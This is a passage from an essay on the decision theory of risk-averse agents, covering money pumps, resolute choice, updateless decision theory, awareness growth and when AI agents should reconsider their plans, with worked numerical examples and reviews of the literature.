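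Devices that penalise or remove the tempting option can help, but a suitable one may be hard to find, and a procrastinator may put off setting it up. Andreou argues that a rational agent may not need one. If it can be rational to make a resolution and follow through, then paying for a device is "needlessly roundabout", and devices serve mainly to make up for irrational irresoluteness. Buchak's account treats the $1 an agent spends to commit itself to keeping B as an ordinary expense, whereas on Andreou's account the agent spends it to make up for a weakness it need not have had.

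A program with a fixed table of actions comes close to following through without a device. It can still swap, but it looks up "keep B" and keeps B. Andreou treats preferences as comparative evaluations and points out that a choice need not express one, since it can come from habit, autopilot, or carrying out an earlier plan without deliberating. A program that never compares A with B after heads is hardly acting against a preference for A.

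Gustafsson could reply that the program still has the preference, because he takes a preference to be a disposition to rank options in a certain way if one were to compare them. If the program still contains its formula, running the formula after heads would rank A first, so the program keeps B against its preference. If the designer has removed the formula, the program no longer has that disposition, so its preferences have changed. A program that follows a table of actions would therefore still face Thornley's dilemma. But this argument depends on counting a ranking that the program never computes as its current preference, and ignoring such a ranking is less obviously irrational than a person doing what they consciously think is worse.

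Bratman thinks it matters how an agent sticks to its plan. Ulysses, tied to the mast, manages himself but does not govern himself while the sirens sing, because his own view of what to do doesn't affect where the ship goes. An agent governs itself over time only if it governs itself at each moment and its intentions at different times fit together, much as the intentions of people acting jointly do.

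This makes willpower hard to explain. In Bratman's example, someone resolves in the morning to have only one drink at a party. They know that at the party they will think it a good idea to have more, and that they will regret it afterwards if they do. At the party, they must either act against their judgement at the time by stopping at one drink or abandon their plan by having more.

Bratman's solution is that one of a planning agent's ends can be to govern itself over time. At the party, this end gives the agent a reason to keep its resolution, and that reason may be strong enough to change its view of what to do. If it does, the agent follows both its plan and its current judgement. Bratman prefers this solution to one based on simply liking steadfastness, which he considers little more than a concern for mental tidiness.

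The proposal resembles the Fine-Grained Approach, but it gives the agent a better reason to care about the plan. As Bratman accepts, though, the agent's other ends can outweigh the one the proposal adds. Suppose that an agent with r(p) = p² values following its plan as much as some fixed sum of money. It keeps B after heads if that sum is above $25, but it takes the sure million after drawing a white ball from the urn only if the sum is above about $653,000. Such an agent no longer cares only about money, so a designer who adds the new end to make a program reliable changes the program's values, even if its attitude to risk stays the same.

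### Two separate questions

A program does not need to govern itself in Bratman's sense to avoid losing money, just as Ulysses got home by having himself tied to the mast. Whether an agent's preferences are rational is a separate question from whether anyone will in fact exploit it. The literature contains arguments that an agent with irrational preferences can escape exploitation, and that an agent with rational preferences can be exploited.

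Rabinowicz thinks that an exploitable agent may be rational. He discusses agents with circular preferences, but his reasoning is general. Suppose a wife prefers y to x and x to z, and her husband prefers z to y. They own x jointly, and either may trade it. A dealer can charge the wife to exchange x for y, the husband to exchange y for z, and the wife again to exchange z for x. The couple now owns x again and has paid three times, although neither partner has circular preferences and each made only sensible trades. Rabinowicz sees an agent's selves at different times as similar to the couple. Coordination between them is desirable, but a failure to coordinate does not show that any of them chose irrationally.

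Gustafsson replies that the people in such comparisons want different things, whereas an agent in a money pump has the same preferences throughout. Each of its selves also knows what the earlier ones did, so one would expect them to be able to coordinate. The agent in the running example partly fits both descriptions, because it uses the same formula before and after the toss, but its earlier and later selves disagree about whether to keep B.

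Gustafsson allows that agents with irrational preferences may never lose any money. His defense of money-pump arguments does not depend on whether money pumps are profitable in practice, so he does not see the finding that people do not let others pump them indefinitely as a problem. If people escape by changing their preferences, he thinks they have learned the argument's lesson.

Thornley's dilemma concerns only whether the preferences are rational. An agent that keeps B against its preference and one that has come to prefer B both refuse the exploiter's fee, but their later choices may differ. The first still values a coin flip for $100 at $25. The second may not, depending on how much of its ranking it changed and for how long.

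## Does the committed agent still have its old attitude to risk?

A designer could test whether commitment had changed an agent's attitude to risk by offering it the coin flip for $100 and seeing whether it still valued the flip at $25. But the test works only if the agent treats the flip as a separate problem. Within a single decision tree, the committed agent's choices can match those of an expected-utility maximiser, and if it plans many gambles together, it may show hardly any caution.

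### A different utility function for each tree

A smooth curve looks straight if one magnifies a small enough piece of it. *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom* (Machina 1982) applies this idea to attitudes to risk. If an agent's value for a lottery changes smoothly with the probabilities, the agent ranks small changes to that lottery as an expected-utility maximiser would. Machina calls the utility function that fits these rankings a local utility function. It generally differs from one lottery to another, and *Local utility functions* (Bardsley 1993) gives an explicit formula for it under some common decision rules. Expected utility theory is the special case in which all the local functions are the same (Machina 1985, *Generalized Expected Utility Analysis and the Nature of Observed Violations*).

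For the agent with r(p) = p², the slope of the local utility function at a payoff x is twice the lottery's chance of paying more than x. The best plan in the running example, refusing the fee and keeping B, has a 75% chance of paying $300 and otherwise pays nothing. Its local utility function has a slope of 2 below $0, 1.5 between $0 and $300, and 0 above $300. Only the plan to pay the fee can lead to a payoff below $0. Subtracting a suitable constant from this function gives the function h that a program could store before the toss.

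| Plan | Rank-dependent value | Average of the local utility |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the fee, keep B | 168.75 | 168.75 |
| Pay the fee | 158.75 | 152.50 |
| Refuse the fee, swap B for A | 150 | 131.25 |

An observer who saw the agent only in this tree could describe it as an expected-utility maximiser that values every dollar equally up to $300. In any other finite tree, an observer could also describe this agent as maximising the expectation of some utility function. Because p² is convex (it curves upwards), a plan's expected local utility is never above its rank-dependent value, and the two are equal for the chosen plan. The chosen plan has the highest rank-dependent value, so it also has the highest expected local utility.

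Suppose the agent chooses once between A and B, with no coin toss beforehand. It takes A, the sure $100. The matching utility function rises by 2 per dollar up to $100 and is flat above that, so A scores 200 and B scores 100.

No utility function fits the agent's choices in both trees. Keeping B in the first tree requires ½·u($300) + ½·u($0) to be greater than u($100), and taking A in the second requires it to be smaller. The agent's violation of independence shows up only when one compares its choices in different trees.

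A local utility function is also a poor guide to what the agent wants in general. The second function is flat above $100, even though the agent prefers a sure $150 to a sure $100. If a sure $150 were available, the agent would choose it, and the matching function would be flat only above $150.

All of this agent's local utility functions are concave, because the chance of getting more than x can only fall as x rises. Machina proved that, for smooth preferences, every local utility function is concave exactly when the agent is cautious in the sense that it dislikes any change that spreads out a lottery's payoffs without altering their average.

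An agent that seeks risk may not look like an expected-utility maximiser even in one tree. Suppose an agent values a lottery at the expected payoff from drawing twice and keeping the better result, and it has three options:

- $100 for sure, which it values at $100
- a 20% chance of $300, which it values at $108
- a 50% chance of $100 and a 10% chance of $300, less $1 in every case, which it values at $121

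The agent chooses the third option, which amounts to tossing a fair coin to decide between the first two and then losing a dollar. An expected-utility maximiser that prefers more money to less would never choose this, because it would do better by taking whichever of the first two it prefers.

### Caring about what did not happen

In debates about advanced AI, the idea of judging whole plans from the start is called updateless decision theory. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed it in 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, which has its own source code and a string of data with all its memories and observations, and must choose an output. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, the theory recommends the policy, or plan, that seems best given the agent's prior beliefs.

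In a standard test case called "counterfactual mugging", a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. After tails, an agent that considers only what can still happen refuses to pay, while an updateless agent pays.

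Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the theory of AI agents, thinks that updatelessness undermines expected utility theory as a whole. In a 2022 comment that *On The Independence Axiom* quotes, he writes that every argument for utility he knows of assumes that once an agent observes something, it stops caring about the possible worlds where it would have observed something else. An updateless agent still cares about those worlds, so these arguments give it no reason to accept independence.

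Garrabrant's example is a married couple who have to move. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and Bob's preference is strong enough that they would choose Boston if these were the only options. But Bob has an 80% chance of a job in California, which he would like much more than either city and Alice would like about as much as Boston. They decide to move to Atlanta if he doesn't get the job.

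One rule that produces these choices is to multiply Alice's average satisfaction by Bob's. Suppose their scores out of 10 are:

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Bob | 1 | 4 | 10 |

If California is left out, Boston beats Atlanta by a product of 20 to 10. With the 80% chance of California included, planning on Atlanta gives Alice an average of 6 and Bob 8.2, for a product of 49.2, while planning on Boston gives them 5 and 8.8, for a product of 44. They therefore plan on Atlanta. If the job falls through and someone offers them Boston for a penny, they decline, because the plan already favoured Bob in the case where he got the job.

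The example is persuasive largely because it involves two people who want to be fair to each other, just as the mother wants to be fair to her children when she tosses a coin to decide which one gets a treat. Garrabrant thinks a single person could reasonably balance different kinds of preference in the same way. That is less plausible for an agent that only wants money, since it has no competing interests to balance.

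A commenter under *On The Independence Axiom* replies that updateless agents satisfy independence when they choose a policy, and have a utility function, even though their separate actions may seem to violate the axiom. This describes the agent in counterfactual mugging well. What it receives after heads depends on what it would do after tails, so the heads branch is not a fixed third lottery of the kind the axiom describes. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser would also pay if it chose its policy before the toss.

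In the same discussion, Dai says that updateless decision theory came partly from noticing that independence seems to fail when an agent is unsure where or when it is. In his example, a person and their newly made copy wake up in identical rooms, and neither knows which one they are. Each can press a button for vaccine A, a button for vaccine B, or a button that gives A to the original and B to the copy. They want at least one of them to have a vaccine that works, so both should press the third button. The value of giving vaccine A to either of them depends on what the other gets. The theory nevertheless used expected utility for uncertainty about mathematical facts. Dai called this a temporary placeholder and says that, as far as he knows, the problem is still open.

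Updatelessness concerns when an agent chooses its policy, and independence concerns how it ranks policies, so an updateless agent may or may not satisfy independence. It can rank policies by expected utility, as Dai's theory mostly does, or by the rank-dependent formula with r(p) = p². The commenter's reply is true of an agent that uses the rank-dependent formula only in a weak sense. Such an agent chooses a single policy from a single starting point, so we can find a utility function that fits the choice afterwards. To show that the agent satisfies independence, we would need a function that still fits when the decision tree changes.

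The cautious agent can also keep using Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. Hanany and Klibanoff describe consistency with earlier plans as the main justification for this rule. A program that stores h can have both the consistency and the updating, because it can revise its probabilities after the toss without recalculating h.

### Planning many gambles together

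The agent may face the choice between A and B more than once. Suppose the gambles are independent, only the total matters, and the agent makes one plan for the whole series.

| Number of choices | Always A | Always B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $75 |
| 2 | $200 | $187.50 |
| 3 | $300 | $309.38 |
| 100 | $10,000 | $14,154.77 |

B pays an average of $50 more than A per choice, so its average lead after n choices is 50n dollars. The agent's deduction for risk grows more slowly, to roughly 85√n dollars, because wins and losses partly cancel out. From the third choice on, the lead is larger than the deduction.

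The agent can do slightly better if it sees each result before its next choice. With three choices, its best plan is worth $310.94: take B until it wins once, and A after that. After two losses, this agent takes B again, although it has won nothing and would prefer A if it considered the third choice alone.

Choosing B instead of A amounts to accepting a bet that wins $200 or loses $100 with equal probability. The economist Paul Samuelson offered a colleague this bet. The colleague refused it but said he would accept a hundred such bets. Samuelson proved that an expected-utility maximiser cannot have both preferences if it would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth it might reach during the series. Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, points out that the agent with r(p) = p² does have both. (Thoma values the hundred bets at $4,004.56, about $150 less than the formula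 gives.)

Armstrong (2009), in *Expected utility without the independence axiom*, had already proved a general result of this kind. In place of independence, Armstrong assumes that the agent never prefers a lottery to getting the lottery's average for certain, and that it values a lottery at close to its average if the standard deviation is small enough relative to that average. If the agent faces enough independent lotteries, each with an average gain above some fixed positive amount and a standard deviation below some fixed limit, the ones it accepts must make up nearly all of the total average gain on offer.

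The proof relies on the total average gain growing at least in proportion to n, while the standard deviation of the total grows at most in proportion to √n. For large n, an agent that accepts everything therefore values the resulting lottery at nearly its full average. If it refuses a substantial share, even the average of what remains is below that value. Expected utility "sneaks in via aggregation", as Armstrong puts it, because the agent prefers accepting everything to refusing a substantial share.

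The agent with r(p) = p² meets both conditions, because the value it gives a lottery is never more than about 0.58 standard deviations below the lottery's average. If it faces 1,200 of Samuelson's bets, it must therefore plan to accept at least 95% of them on average.

Armstrong's averages are of utility, and the agent's utility function has to be given in advance. Joint planning can remove caution that comes from r(p), but not caution that comes from a concave utility function.

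Thoma applies this reasoning to a whole life. Suppose an agent can cycle to work, which always takes the same time, or take a train that may be early or late. If the payoffs are like those of Samuelson's bet, an agent that plans two journeys together cycles both times. If its plan also includes an unrelated choice between a reliable restaurant and a risky one, it takes the train both times and eats at the risky restaurant. Real agents make thousands of such choices. Thoma argues that a resolute agent should consider them all together, because each affects how it ought to make the others, and that it will then treat small gambles almost as an expected-utility maximiser would.

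If the agent has already planned to take B a hundred times and doesn't yet know any of the results, adding the coin flip for $100 raises the value of its plan by $48.59. The agent still uses r(p) = p², but a designer who offered it the flip would conclude that it was nearly indifferent to risk.

Thoma presents this as a problem for Buchak's theory. If agents plan over their whole lives, r(p) hardly affects their small choices. If they may plan over any period, the same r(p) is compatible with accepting every gamble, refusing every gamble or almost anything in between, so it no longer describes a steady disposition. This counts against a theory meant to explain people's everyday caution. A program's designer can make its behaviour steady by fixing the planning period, but the period then matters as much as r(p).

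An agent that plans each choice separately stays cautious, and it need not suffer a sure loss. If it takes A three times, it gets $300, which is less than the value of the best plan but more than it would have received if every B had lost. Thoma also notes that a sophisticated chooser may accept the gambles if it never knows which choice will be the last, because it then has no final step to reason backwards from.

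In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson shows that the convergence has many exceptions. One occurs when the options have equal averages. If A paid $150, the same as B's average, the agent would always take A, however many choices there were, because the options would differ only by the deduction of roughly 85√n dollars. Another occurs when the stakes are high. Suppose that, besides the hundred ordinary choices, the agent must choose between a sure $100,000 and an even chance of $300,000. It values the sure money $25,000 more than the gamble when it considers this choice alone, and about $24,600 more when it includes the hundred ordinary choices.

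The agent may also have to face a choice very many times before it prefers to gamble. In an example from Wilkinson, a donor can cure one person of blindness for certain or take a 1% chance of curing 101 people. Wilkinson reports that an agent with r(p) = p² prefers the gamble once it faces the choice 11 times. That cannot be right, because 11 gambles have only about a 10% chance of curing anyone, and under the formula they are worth about 1.1 cures, compared with 11 certain ones. The gamble's average advantage is so small that the agent would need to face the choice about 320,000 times before preferring it. An agent that faces only a few thousand such choices will choose the certain cure every time.

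*On The Independence Axiom* raises a different objection, that Armstrong's theorem assumes gains and losses add together, whereas wealth often compounds. Suppose that each round an agent stakes all its wealth on a fair coin flip that raises it by 50% or cuts it by 40%. Starting from $100, its average wealth after one, two and three rounds is $105, $110.25 and $115.76. The agent with r(p) = p² values these prospects at $82.50, $74.81 and $69.82. Planning more rounds together makes the bet less attractive to it.

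This happens because the amount at stake grows with the agent's wealth, so the standard deviations have no fixed upper limit and Armstrong's theorem doesn't apply. The objection is correct for agents that care about wealth itself. But if the agent's utility is the logarithm of its wealth, compounding returns turn into sums, and the theorem can apply again, with the average logarithm of wealth in place of average wealth.

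### Where the plan begins

A plan's value also depends on the moment from which the agent assesses it. Suppose that the choice between A and B arises only if two events happen in turn, the first with probability 5/9 and the second with probability 9/10. If either fails to happen, the ticket pays $300. The overall chance of reaching the choice is 1/2, as in the running example. Three copies of the same program, all with r(p) = p², start planning at different times:

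| When the plan begins | Chance of reaching the choice | Lead of B over A | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before both events | 50% | $18.75 | B |
| After the first event | 90% | −$11.25 | A |
| After both events | 100% | −$25 | A |

When they reach the choice, the programs have the same options, the same information about the gamble and the same formula for ranking lotteries. Someone who knew only these three things could not predict what each program would do. Similarly, a program that planned three choices together and lost the first two gambles takes B at the third choice, but a replacement that starts planning at that point takes A.

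A designer could start the plan when the program begins a task or when it first runs. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* considers an agent that acts on the commitments it would have made when it came into existence, or soon afterwards, once it knew the basic facts about the universe. The agent works these out as the need arises, because it could not have worked out every useful commitment at the start. Dai's theory goes back further, to the agent's prior beliefs.

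If the plan starts earlier, it includes more branches that the agent now knows to be closed, and the payoffs in those branches affect what the agent does. An agent that plans from its prior beliefs might gamble today because it would have been rich in a world that it ruled out long ago. Its designer therefore has to specify what the agent believed about such worlds and how much money it expected to have in them.

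## What happens when the agent meets choices it did not foresee?

An agent needs a decision tree to plan from the start, and so far the tree has always been complete. The agent in the running example knew about the coin, both of the exploiter's offers and every payoff. A program in real use will eventually face an unforeseen tree, meaning a decision problem with options, events or outcomes missing from the model it used to plan.

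A new option is a choice the agent didn't know it would have, such as a better swap offered after heads. A new event is a chance occurrence the agent left out of its model, such as the coin rolling down a drain or a relative leaving the agent $1,000. A new kind of outcome is one the agent's ranking doesn't cover. For example, an agent that values only dollars cannot compare B with a week's holiday until someone extends its utility function.

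These surprises damage a stored plan in different ways. If a new option appears, a fixed table of actions still has an entry to follow, though that entry doesn't account for the new option. If a new event occurs, the table has no entry to follow. A program with a running threshold can adjust for an unexpected payment by subtracting it from the threshold, but it can't do the same for something that isn't an amount of money, such as a holiday.

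Surprises can cost an agent money, but Gustafsson would not call the loss a money pump, because the agent in a money pump knows the whole set-up in advance. He also mentions a test from Briggs, on which the exploiter may know more than the agent but must behave as the agent expects. A surprise offer fails that test too. Such losses therefore matter in practice to a designer who wants the program to do well, but they are not evidence that its preferences are irrational.

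### Four responses to an unexpected offer

Suppose that the agent with r(p) = p² has refused the fee and stored its plan. The coin lands heads, and someone unexpectedly offers it $250 for sure in exchange for B. It could respond in four ways:

- follow the stored actions, which means looking up "keep B" and keeping it
- use the stored function h, which scores each possible total payoff, and take the option with the highest average score
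- replan from the present, valuing what is still available with r(p) = p² and ignoring tails
- replan from the start, adding the new offer to the original tree and asking which plan it would have ranked highest before the toss

Getting $250 on heads and $300 on tails is worth $250 + 0.5² × $50 = $262.50 before the toss. Keeping B is worth $168.75, so an agent that follows its stored actions gives up $93.75 in starting value. The other three responses all lead the agent to accept the $250. For example, under the stored function, $250 scores 206.25 and B scores 56.25 on average. An agent that maximises CVaR and has stored a threshold of $300 also accepts, because $250 falls short of the threshold by $50 and B falls short by an average of $150.

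Less generous offers separate the responses:

| Surprise after heads | Follow stored actions | Use stored function | Replan from the present | Replan from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250 for B | Keeps B | Takes $250 | Takes $250 | Takes $250 |
| $140 for B | Keeps B | Keeps B | Takes $140 | Takes $140 |
| $105 for B | Keeps B | Keeps B | Takes $105 | Keeps B |
| $1,000 windfall, then the choice between A and B | Keeps B | Cannot rank them | Swaps B for A | Depends on tails |

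The last column shows values on the assumption that the offer was certain to come if the coin landed heads. A plan to take $140 is then worth $180 before the toss, so following the stored function and turning the offer down costs the agent $11.25. The function is accurate only for small changes to the original plan, and replacing B in half of all cases is not a small change. A plan to take $105 is worth $153.75, which is $15 less than keeping B.

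The windfall does more harm. Suppose the agent receives an unexpected $1,000 after heads, before the exploiter offers the swap. Its total will now be at least $1,000 whatever it does. The stored function is flat above $300, because the original plan could not pay more than that, so A and B get the same score. For the CVaR agent, the remaining threshold is −$700, and neither option falls short of it. Both programs are now indifferent between A and B, and each would also be indifferent to giving away $700 of the windfall.

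To replan from the start, the agent has to decide whether the windfall would also have come after tails, a branch it never saw. If so, every outcome rises by $1,000, and keeping B is still worth $18.75 more than swapping. If the money would have come only after heads, the $300 on tails becomes the worst outcome. Keeping B is then worth $493.75 and swapping $500, so the agent should swap. How likely the windfall was doesn't affect which option is better.

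### How replanning lets the old reversal return

Replanning from the present handles the $250 offer well, but it also reopens the choice between A and B, which the agent had settled before the toss. Even a bad offer can trigger this. If the program replans from the present whenever anything unexpected happens, and someone unexpectedly offers $1 for B, it compares $1 with $100 for A and $75 for B. It turns down the dollar and swaps B for A, which means it carries out a plan worth $150 instead of $168.75.

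An agent can expect to face surprises without knowing what they will be. If it is likely enough to replan after heads, it does better to pay the exploiter's $10 fee, just as it does when it is likely to lose its stored instruction. A commitment that lapses at each surprise is therefore of little use when surprises are common.

An agent that satisfies independence gets the same answer whether it replans from the present or from the start, so the only downside of replanning is the time and computation it takes.

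### What probability should the surprise have had?

Replanning from the start avoids both the missed $250 and the reversal. But the agent must say how likely the offer was before the toss, when it had not thought of it. Suppose the offer would have come after heads with probability q. By the agent's original ranking, a sure payment is then worth taking instead of B if it is above

150 − 25q dollars.

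The cutoff is $125 if the offer was certain to come, and it approaches the stored function's cutoff of $150 as the offer becomes less likely. An agent offered $140 should accept if q, the probability of the offer, is above 0.4 and refuse otherwise.

Philosophers call the discovery of new possibilities "awareness growth". An agent can use the standard Bayesian rule to revise its probabilities when it learns which of the possibilities on its list are true. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, points out that there is no equally satisfactory account of how to revise them when the list gets longer.

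One popular proposal, associated with the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø, is "reverse Bayesianism". Macé, Clifton and Kollin summarise it in *Open-minded updatelessness* as the rule that the probabilities of two old, incompatible possibilities should stay in the same ratio. If the agent realises that the coin could land on its edge, and gives this a 2% chance, then heads and tails drop from 50% to 49% each.

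Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that discovering a new possibility may give the agent evidence about the old ones. If the agent realises for the first time that the exploiter could be using a weighted coin, it has some reason to doubt that heads and tails are equally likely. The objection seems correct, and it matters most when the surprise comes from someone with an interest in the agent's choice.

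Even where reverse Bayesianism is right, it does less to determine the cautious agent's choice than an expected-utility maximiser's. Suppose the coin lands heads 90% of the time. The agent with r(p) = p² plans to swap B for A because it values that plan $11.25 more than keeping B. It then discovers a third possible result, which has a 20% chance and pays $300, as tails does. The chance of heads falls to 72% and that of tails to 8%, so their ratio is still nine to one. But the agent now values keeping B $7.20 more than swapping. An expected-utility maximiser would not have changed its plan, because its choice after heads depends only on the chances within that branch. The cautious agent's choice also depends on the probability of the new event, which reverse Bayesianism does not directly constrain.

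de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that orthodox Bayesianism needs no amendment, because becoming aware of something means drawing finer distinctions among possibilities one already had. On this view, the agent had given heads a probability of one half all along, and it now divides that half into "heads with an offer" and "heads without". This fits the $250 offer rather well. The agent still has to decide how to divide the half, however, which means choosing q.

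### Open-minded and closed-minded commitment

Macé and colleagues apply these ideas to updateless agents, which follow the policy that looked best from their prior beliefs. A closed-minded agent ignores its new awareness and keeps to the old plan. An open-minded agent uses a form of replanning from the start. It works out what its prior should have been, given everything it is now aware of. It then considers the policies consistent with what it has already done and switches to the one that would have been best by that prior.

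One example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. Alice's opponent can predict her policy perfectly, and she assumes it will drive on only if it expects her to swerve. She gets 0 if she drives on and the opponent swerves, −1 if she swerves and the opponent does not, and −10 if they crash. She commits to driving on whatever happens, expecting the opponent to swerve. It drives straight at her, and she realises only then that some opponents are crazy and never swerve.

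If Alice is closed-minded, she drives on. If she is open-minded, she works out how likely a crazy opponent should have seemed at the start. Her expected loss is 10 times that probability if she always drives on and 1 if she is willing to swerve, so she swerves if the probability is above 1/10.

But a normal predictor can foresee this too. It can deliberately drive on to make Alice think of crazy opponents and swerve. She then gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that in problems like this an agent cannot always both follow the policy that was best in advance, according to its improved prior, and be safe from opponents who deliberately widen its awareness. They prefer the policy that is best in advance and accept that opponents will sometimes exploit it.

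That preference is sensible if most surprises are accidents, but the case for a closed mind is stronger if opponents choose most of them. Macé and colleagues allow that an open-minded agent might decide to become closed-minded. It could have reason to if revising plans takes too much computation, if it expects to acquire beliefs or preferences that it doesn't now endorse, or if other agents treat it better when they can easily simulate its policy.

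*A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* starts from a repeated version of counterfactual mugging, which is an awkward case for a closed-minded updateless agent. The predictor asks the agent for money, the agent pays, and a week later the predictor returns with the same request about the same coin toss. The agent still uses its original prior, which makes the toss fifty-fifty, so it pays again. At $100 a week, it would have paid $5,200 after a year because of one toss whose result it has known since the first week.

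### Soto's argument that committing early settles little

Agents that others can predict may gain by committing before their opponents do, as in the game of Chicken. Macé and colleagues worry that this could push early advanced AI systems to commit while still ignorant of much that matters. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Martín Soto argues against some people's hope that sufficiently intelligent agents would avoid such trouble simply by being updateless.

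Soto's main point is that an agent must decide which future information each of its future actions may depend on. If it lets an action depend on what it learns, it can respond well to more situations, but others may be able to manipulate it through what it learns. Soto thinks no rule can make this choice correctly whatever the agent believes. Each agent has to choose based on its own prior, before it knows much about the others. Agents with different priors may therefore adopt policies that clash, and an agent that fixed its policy early may be stuck with a policy based on a bad prior.

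Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found this branch of decision theory, replied that an updateless agent learns everything it can and responds to each discovery as its past self would have wanted. Learning therefore does it no harm unless another agent deliberately punishes it for knowing something. Soto accepts this description but thinks the difficulty is that the past self had poor information when it decided which responses it wanted.

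Another commenter suggests that agents should update on the results of their own calculations but not on what they observe, so they would never have a reason to avoid thinking. Soto doubts that calculation and observation can be separated so neatly, or that rival agents would all respect the boundary. A third reply defends open-mindedness. If an agent knows of a specific reason why revising its policy would be harmful, open-minded reasoning already takes that reason into account. If the agent knows of no such reason, assuming that revising does more harm than good would be arbitrary.

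Soto's argument is strong when others respond to the agent's policy, but much weaker otherwise. In the running example, how the coin lands does not depend on what the agent would do after heads, so the agent can let its choice depend on a sincere offer of $250 without any strategic disadvantage. It still has to choose q, but a poor guess lowers the starting value of its plan by at most $18.75, since the cutoff always lies between $125 and $150.

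### How easily should an agent reopen its plan?

An agent could replan from the start after every surprise, but this may take a lot of computation. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani asks when a program should reopen a settled plan. In his example, someone has bought train tickets and booked a hotel to see a Broadway musical when a favourite artist announces a concert near home. Cariani separates the decision to reconsider the trip from the decision to change it, because a person may reconsider and still go to New York.

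Cariani builds on a design from the 1980s by Michael Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack. A program with this design ignores options that conflict with its plan unless they pass a separate test. The test has to take less computation than full deliberation, since otherwise the program might as well deliberate every time. It must also be wrong sometimes, because a test that always predicted the right choice would make deliberation unnecessary. Cariani proposes that a program should reconsider its plan when a conflicting option is good enough in some respect that takes almost no computation to check.

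In the running example, the agent could test options by the least they can pay. It could store "keep B, but think again if an option pays at least $150 for certain". This test excludes A, the $1 offer and the $105 offer, and admits the $250 offer. It also wrongly excludes a $140 offer if the agent should have expected it, which costs up to $11.25 in starting value. The program must still use the ranking from the start to judge any option that passes the test. If the test admitted everything above $100 and the program then replanned from the present, it would give up B for $105.

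Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos analysed a similar trade-off in 2006. In their model, a saver expects to be tempted to overspend and to learn later how much they really need to spend. Fixing their spending in advance would protect them from temptation but leave them unable to meet a real need. The best restriction always includes a minimum level of saving, and under some conditions no other restriction is needed. The $150 rule is a restriction of the same kind. But the saver already knows the range of needs that may arise, so the result does not cover a surprise outside that range, such as the holiday.

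Tewari's *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) sets out a more detailed theory for programs whose plans break partway through, for example because an airline cancels a flight. The program can repair the plan, make a new one or give up the goal. The more of the plan the damage affects, the more a repair costs and the worse the repaired plan is. A new plan has a fixed cost, but it usually differs more from the original than a repaired plan does, which matters if other people have relied on the original. In the model, the best policy is to repair the plan when the damage is below some threshold and otherwise to make a new one, or to give up if even a new plan isn't worth its cost.

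The number of steps the program must recheck after one breaks depends on how the steps are connected. If a plan has 20 steps that must follow one another, the program has to recheck 10.5 steps on average, counting the broken one. If the same steps form four independent chains of five, the average is only three.

Tewari also proves that if making a new plan takes no effort, the only remaining reason to keep a worse old one is that others depend on it. This conclusion holds for agents that satisfy independence. Language models are making planning much easier, so a program of this kind that works alone would be left with no reason for commitment. The conclusion fails for the agent with r(p) = p², because Tewari's model values every plan from the moment after the disruption, which for this agent means replanning from the present. Replanning after heads lowers the value of the agent's position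 before the toss by $18.75, so it has a reason to keep its plan even if nobody else depends on it.

### Early experiments in Tileworld

Researchers began testing how firmly programs should hold to their plans around 1990, in a simulated grid called Tileworld. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, compared bold agents, which never reconsider a plan until they have finished it, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. ("Cautious" here has nothing to do with risk.)

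Ten years later, Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, added an agent that decides for itself when to reconsider. In their version, an agent moves around a 20-by-20 grid and scores 10 points for each hole it reaches. A new hole appears every 60 to 240 time steps and lasts 240 to 960 steps. They varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent, on a scale from 1 to 80, and how long planning took, from 0 to 4 steps. They ran 25 trials of 15,000 steps for each setting.

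When planning took no time, the bold agent did better in slow worlds, and the cautious agent did better once the rate of change passed about 28. The adaptive agent beat both at every speed. It divided the average distance to a square on the grid by the estimated number of holes that had appeared since its last plan, and carried on if its current target was closer than the result. For example, if the average distance was 10 squares and two holes had probably appeared, it kept going only if its target was less than 5 squares away.

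When planning took 4 steps, the cautious agent suffered most, because it stopped to plan after every move. The adaptive agent then scored about as well as the bold one but made far fewer moves. It also gave up its plans sooner when planning took longer, which Schut and Wooldridge attribute to the extra holes that appear while the agent is planning. In Tewari's model, by contrast, a larger penalty for replanning makes an agent keep its plan for longer. The model treats that penalty as a fixed amount, whereas replanning in Tileworld takes time, during which the world changes.

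The holes were only partly unforeseen. The adaptive agent had no advance information about when or where the next hole would appear, but its designers had specified how often to expect one. It also had information about what a hole was worth, and no new kinds of object appeared.

### Tests of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the actions. Many of these agents write out a plan in words and can rewrite it at any step. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) told Llama-3.3-70B to make a new plan at every step, at longer fixed intervals or never. They ran each version 100 times in Crafter, a game resembling Minecraft, and 100 times in a maze-like graph that the agent could see only in part. In both, agents that planned at an intermediate frequency did best. Agents that planned at every step used more computation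 and did worse.

Paglieri and colleagues attribute part of the loss to instability. An agent that keeps rewriting its plan may switch back and forth between goals or retrace its steps. In their framework, this loss grows with the frequency of planning and shrinks as the plans get better. The models they used date from 2024, and newer ones that make better plans can presumably replan more often without losing more. Better plans would not be enough for the agent with r(p) = p², because it swaps B for A after heads even if it calculates everything correctly.

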